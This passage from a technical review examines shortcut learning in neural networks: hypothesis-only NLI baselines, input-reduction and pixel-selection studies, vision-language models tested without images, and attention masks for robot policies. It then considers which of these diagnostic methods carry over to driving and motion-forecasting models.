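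The written reasoning doesn't reliably close this gap. Cercola and colleagues found that replacing it with reasoning from another scene hardly changed the planned distance. But *VLADriveBench* (2026) inserted reasoning about a car ahead while the same model was driving on an empty simulated road, and after 5.9 seconds the car had travelled 20.1 m less. An explicit reason to brake may have more effect than a random swap, but the two results are hard to reconcile fully.

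One proposed remedy is to remove the numbers. *Locating and Repairing Domain Shift in VLM Trajectory Planning* does this and gives the model three successive images, from which it has to work out its movement. The model then has to use its cameras, but it may use them only to estimate how fast the car has been going, and not to look for obstacles. Cercola and colleagues tested VaVAM, which receives video but no explicit speed, and it collided in the same scenes and at the same rate as Alpamayo-1.5.

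## What does research on shortcuts in language and vision add?

Driving planners can stay close to a human's recorded path while making little use of their cameras. Researchers in language and vision have tested for this kind of shortcut for years by removing part of the input and measuring how well a model still answers. Most of their tasks have one right answer per example, so luck affects the results less than in traffic, where a forecast may score well only because one driver happened to do what it predicted.

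If a model trained on only part of the input does well, that part is sufficient for the score. If a model trained on the full input gives the same answer when part of it is removed, the model is insensitive to that part. There is reason to suspect that the part misled the model only if the model does better without it.

### Four levels of decision rule

Geirhos and colleagues sort the rules that a network might learn by where they work. For the task of telling stars from moons, the levels look like this:

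| Rule | Training pictures | New pictures from the same source | Pictures with a different layout or size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer "star" if any pixel is white | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Memorise each training picture | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Go by position, or by the number of white pixels | Works | Works | Fails |
| Go by shape | Works | Works | Works |

Counting white pixels works because the moons are smaller than the stars. Position, size and shape all predict the same label for every picture from the original source, so only pictures for which they predict different labels can show which rule a network has learned.

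Which rule a network learns depends on how easy each one is to learn, and Geirhos and colleagues name four influences on this. The first is the architecture. Their fully connected network learned the position rule, which a convolutional network could not have done. The second is the data, since larger datasets usually contain the same shortcuts. The third is the standard training algorithm, which favours simple functions. The fourth is the usual classification loss, which encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple rule that works. If the position rule already gives the right label a probability of 99%, the loss is −log 0.99, or about 0.01 per picture, so learning the shapes as well could lower it by 0.01 at most.

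A forecaster's loss doesn't fall to zero like this, because no simple rule predicts exact positions, but continuing the target's motion already removes most of the loss.

### Language inference from half the input

In natural language inference, a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis is true given the premise (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). For the SNLI dataset, crowd workers received photo captions as premises and wrote one hypothesis of each kind for each caption.

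In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple word-counting classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. The classifier could exploit the habits of the workers who wrote the hypotheses. To contradict a caption, they often added a negation or wrote that someone was sleeping, and to write a neutral sentence, they often added a purpose, such as "to catch a stick". In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) found that a neural network without premises did better than always choosing the most common label on six of ten datasets.

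These results show that the hypothesis alone is enough to get much of the score, but they don't show what a model does when it has both sentences. Gururangan and colleagues therefore split the SNLI test set by whether the hypothesis-only classifier had been right. DIIN, a strong model that received both sentences, scored 93.4% on the examples the classifier got right and 72.7% on the rest.

They conclude that such models rely heavily on the workers' habits, but DIIN's score of 72.7% is partly evidence against this. A model that followed the same cues as the classifier would have scored zero on those examples, because they are the ones where the cues led to a wrong answer. DIIN must therefore have used the premise a good deal, and some of the remaining gap may be because those examples are inherently harder.

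### Being able to use a cue and relying on it

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested this distinction directly in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They took examples that a model could solve from partial or superficial cues and rewrote the context to change the right answer. For example, one hypothesis was that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. In the original premise, she was walking the ox in a green field, and in the new one, the ox carried her through the Sahara.

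RoBERTa, a language model trained on both sentences, was right on 76% to 90% of the edited SNLI examples for five of the six possible changes of label. For changes from neutral to entailment it was right on only 42%, which Srikanth and Rudinger overlook when they describe its accuracy as consistently above 70%. A word-counting model given both sentences got 16%. So RoBERTa had learned to use the premise, although the training data would have let it score 70% without one. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covers more tasks and finds that some models do rely on partial input, depending on the task and the data.

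A cue that works on partial input may also be valid. Gururangan and colleagues point out that the workers' habits don't make any example incorrect, and that a dog really is an animal. A vague statement such as "there are animals outdoors" is more likely to be true than a specific one, so a sensible reader would lean towards judging it true before reading the premise. In the same way, a forecaster is right to expect a car to keep its speed until something in the scene suggests otherwise.

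A small gap between results with and without the context does not prove that a model has taken a shortcut. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) contains examples that people wrote to fool existing models. On the second round of these, RoBERTa scored 43.3% with the premise and 42.6% without it. The same training gave about 86% on another dataset, so the test was most likely too hard for the model to benefit from the premise. Pedestrian forecasting models that gained nothing from neighbours' movements may have had the same problem.

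### One-word questions and fifty-pixel images

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, started from complete inputs and removed one word at a time. They defined the importance of word $x_i$ as the confidence that the model loses without it:

$$g(x_i)=f(y\mid x)-f(y\mid x_{-i})$$

Here $f(y\mid x)$ is the probability the model gives its original answer $y$, and $x_{-i}$ is the input without word $i$. They kept removing unimportant words as long as the answer stayed the same. In one example, a model had to find the answer to "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" in a paragraph. It still gave the right answer when only the word "did" remained of the question, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

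On average, about two words of each question and one or two words of each hypothesis remained. People could no longer do the tasks with so little input. On questions about pictures, their accuracy fell from 76% to 41%. The models' insensitivity to missing words shows in how few words they needed, not in the unchanged answers themselves, because the procedure stops before the answer changes and favours removals that keep confidence high.

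Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence, since the models had never been trained to be unsure about a fragment. They trained the models further, rewarding high entropy on the shortened inputs. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability. With three labels, it is 0.11 for probabilities of 98%, 1% and 1%, and 1.10 when all three are equal. After this training, questions about paragraphs could be cut to an average of 5.0 words before the model's answer changed, compared with 2.3 before, and accuracy on complete questions hardly changed. At least part of the strange behaviour therefore came from inputs unlike anything in training, as with the missing road.

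Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, did something similar with CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny pictures in ten categories. They blanked pixels step by step, keeping those that best preserved the network's confidence in its own answer, until 5% remained, which is about 50 pixels. These are the results for one design, ResNet18:

| Pixels in training | Pixels in testing | Accuracy |
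|---|---|---|
| All | All | 95.2% |
| All | Selected 5% | 94.8% |
| All | Random 5% | 10.1% |
| Selected 5% | Selected 5% | 95.0% |
| Random 5% | Random 5% | 51.3% |

People were right on only 19% of the pictures with selected pixels. Carter and colleagues call it overinterpretation when a model finds strong evidence in patterns that mean nothing to people. They take the fourth row as proof that the selected pixels contain real statistical information that carries over to new pictures.

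The way the pixels were selected may exaggerate this result. They were chosen to preserve the original network's answer, which was right about 95% of the time, so their positions alone may indicate the correct answer. Training a network on the positions without the colours would measure this effect. Random pixels avoid the problem, and accuracy with them is still 51.3%, about five times the rate of guessing.

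A second ResNet18, trained from a different random start, correctly classified only 25.8% of the pictures when they were reduced to the pixels selected for the first. The two networks had the same design and training data but relied on different details, like the QEANets that differed in which neighbours helped.

### Vision-language models without the image

Models that answer questions about pictures often do well without the pictures. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports that four frontier models kept on average 70% to 80% of their accuracy on six benchmarks when the images were removed, with the highest shares on medical questions. Guessing accounts for some of this. If a model scores 60% with the pictures and picks one of four answers at random without them, it still scores about 25%, which is 42% of its original accuracy.

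*MMGist* (2026) gives two other reasons why models can answer without the image. Sometimes the wording leaves only one plausible answer, and sometimes the question asks for a fact that the model has already learned. On AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, accuracy from the text alone was 66.7%.

Removing an input is now a common check on new benchmarks. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026) introduces a Polish benchmark and tests models without the image and also without the question. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) argues that this check misses questions a model could learn to answer from patterns in the test set itself. It proposes fitting a simple model to the text of one part of the test set and scoring it on the rest, to audit the benchmark rather than any particular model.

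A model that does well without an image may still use the image when it has one. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models on POPE, a benchmark of questions about whether a certain object is in an image. Without the image, the models scored between 50% and 57%, close to guessing, so they use it. But they don't need much of it. Blacking out three quarters of the image lowered the accuracy of one model, Qwen3-VL-32B, only from 96% to 81%.

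Lan and colleagues then covered only the object they were asking about. When they blacked out its exact shape, Qwen3-VL-32B still answered that it was present in 90% of cases, compared with 96% before. But a black silhouette can reveal what the object is, and covering the whole rectangle around it lowered the figure to 74%. Even then, answering that the object is present isn't clearly a mistake, since a black rectangle on a table laid for dinner may well hide a plate.

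The fairest test replaced the object with an unrelated one, so that the right answer became "no". Six models still answered "yes" in 27% to 63% of cases. These are real errors if the image editor removed every trace of the original object.

### Masks that tell a robot where to look

Robot policies that learn by imitation can fail when an irrelevant object appears on the table. Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models*, trained a separate network to mark the parts of a camera image that matter, such as the robot and the object it has to pick up. While training the policy, they added a penalty for looking elsewhere:

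$$L=L_{\text{action}}+\lambda\sum_i (a_i-w_i)^2$$

$L_{\text{action}}$ is the ordinary imitation loss, $a_i$ is the share of the policy's attention on image patch $i$, and $w_i$ is the share of the marked area that lies in that patch. Suppose an image has two patches, a cup that matters and a curtain that doesn't. A policy that gives 60% of its attention to the curtain has a penalty of 0.72, and a policy that gives it 10% has a penalty of 0.02. After training, the policy receives the full image without a mask.

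These are the average success rates for a policy called π0.5:

| Setting | Ordinary training | With masks in training |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated tasks, familiar scenes | 83% | 88% |
| The same tasks, with distracting objects | 41% | 71% |
| Five real tasks, familiar scenes | 60% | 69% |
| The same tasks, with distractions | 27% | 53% |

The ordinary policy does much better once the distracting objects are gone, which resembles the improvement in forecasts after deletions. But the policy trained on the scene without those objects, so their unfamiliarity could explain the difference even if it learned no shortcut. The gain from the masks is better evidence that the policy had been using the wrong parts of the image.

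Other robotics work masks the input. *Robots that Collaborate* (2026) covers the human partner in training images, because the robot will later work with another robot and shouldn't depend on skin or clothing. *TransMASK* (2026) learns its mask without labels and reports at least 30% better results than rival methods in changed scenes. But a learned mask can itself fail in a new scene, and *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization* (2026) finds that earlier learned masks generalise rather weakly. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) adds that discarding a whole input, such as one camera, can help a policy generalise but removes information that other tasks may need.

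### Why improvement needs the most controls

Researchers can show that partial input is sufficient if a model given only that input beats guessing. They can test for insensitivity by comparing a model's answers before and after removing part of the input, even if they don't know the correct answers. An improvement after removal is harder to interpret, because it can also come from luck, a different model or the way someone chose the part to remove. It is also rarer, because a model that used its input well would not do better on average without it.

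The few improvements in these studies all have such explanations:

- On one of the ten inference datasets, Poliak and colleagues scored 86.6% without the premise, against a best published result of 80.6% with it. That result was also the dataset's original baseline and came from a different model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the premise.
- The networks of Carter and colleagues were slightly more confident with 5% of the pixels than with all of them. Their accuracy did not rise, and the selection had favoured pixels that kept confidence high.
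- Two of the models that Lan and colleagues tested did slightly better on POPE after losing a random quarter of their encoded image. The gains were small, and the study gives no spread over repeated draws.

Carter and colleagues have firmer evidence that training on incomplete images can help. Dropping a random fifth of the pixels in both training and testing raised ResNet18's accuracy on corrupted images from 75.1% to 80.4%, averaged over five runs, and lowered it on clean images from 95.2% to 94.2%. As with dropping neighbours in training, this doesn't show that the dropped pixels had misled the network trained on full images.

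In forecasting, by contrast, more than 40% of predictions can improve after a deletion. Much of this difference comes from how predictions are scored. If removing a word lowers a classifier's probability for the right label from 0.90 to 0.88, the answer is still right and accuracy doesn't change. But shifting a predicted path by two centimetres almost always makes minADE slightly better or worse. Forecasting studies therefore count tiny changes as improvements, even though a classification study would not register changes that small.

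### Which methods carry over to traffic

Geirhos and colleagues argue that a good test under changed conditions needs a well-defined intended solution. A classifier's answer to pure noise, for example, can't be right or wrong. An edited premise meets this requirement because it has a new correct label. But a traffic scene with a car deleted has many acceptable futures, and the only recorded one happened with the car present.

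Partial-input baselines, which use only some of the available inputs, are easy to apply to motion forecasting, and Schöller and colleagues have already used one for pedestrians. If a baseline given only past motion scores well, past motion is enough to achieve most of the score, but a forecaster given the full context may still use the other inputs.

Splitting the test set into easy and hard examples works less well for motion forecasting than for language inference. A careful reader can usually solve the inference examples that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong. But in some of the scenes where a forecast from past motion fails, the driver did something nobody could have predicted, so poor results on the hard scenes are weaker evidence of a shortcut.

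Input reduction would need a new stopping rule, because a forecaster has no single label to preserve. One could repeatedly delete the neighbour whose removal changes the predicted distribution least, and stop when the forecast has moved by, say, half a metre. This doesn't use the true path, so the result doesn't depend on what the driver happened to do. If a distant parked van remained after the car braking just ahead had been deleted, the forecaster would probably be relying on the wrong neighbour.

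Feng and colleagues' remedy doesn't transfer directly to motion forecasting. Complete uncertainty may be appropriate for a one-word question, but a car travelling at 10 metres per second will probably move further along the road whether or not the forecaster has information about its neighbours. When that information is missing, the forecast should widen only as much as the loss warrants.

Masks are harder to draw for traffic scenes than for a robot's tabletop. The human labels of which neighbours are relevant can miss indirect influence, so a forecaster trained on them might learn to ignore useful warning signs.

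Changing the context works best when the change makes some futures impossible. If a truck is parked across the lane, every path through it is wrong, even though nobody can say exactly how a driver would respond. One can therefore insert the truck and measure how much probability the forecaster still assigns to those paths, without needing a recorded future. Cercola and colleagues did much the same to a planner with their simulated obstacles. The test detects only impossible predictions, so a forecaster that predicted every driver would brake at the last moment would still pass.
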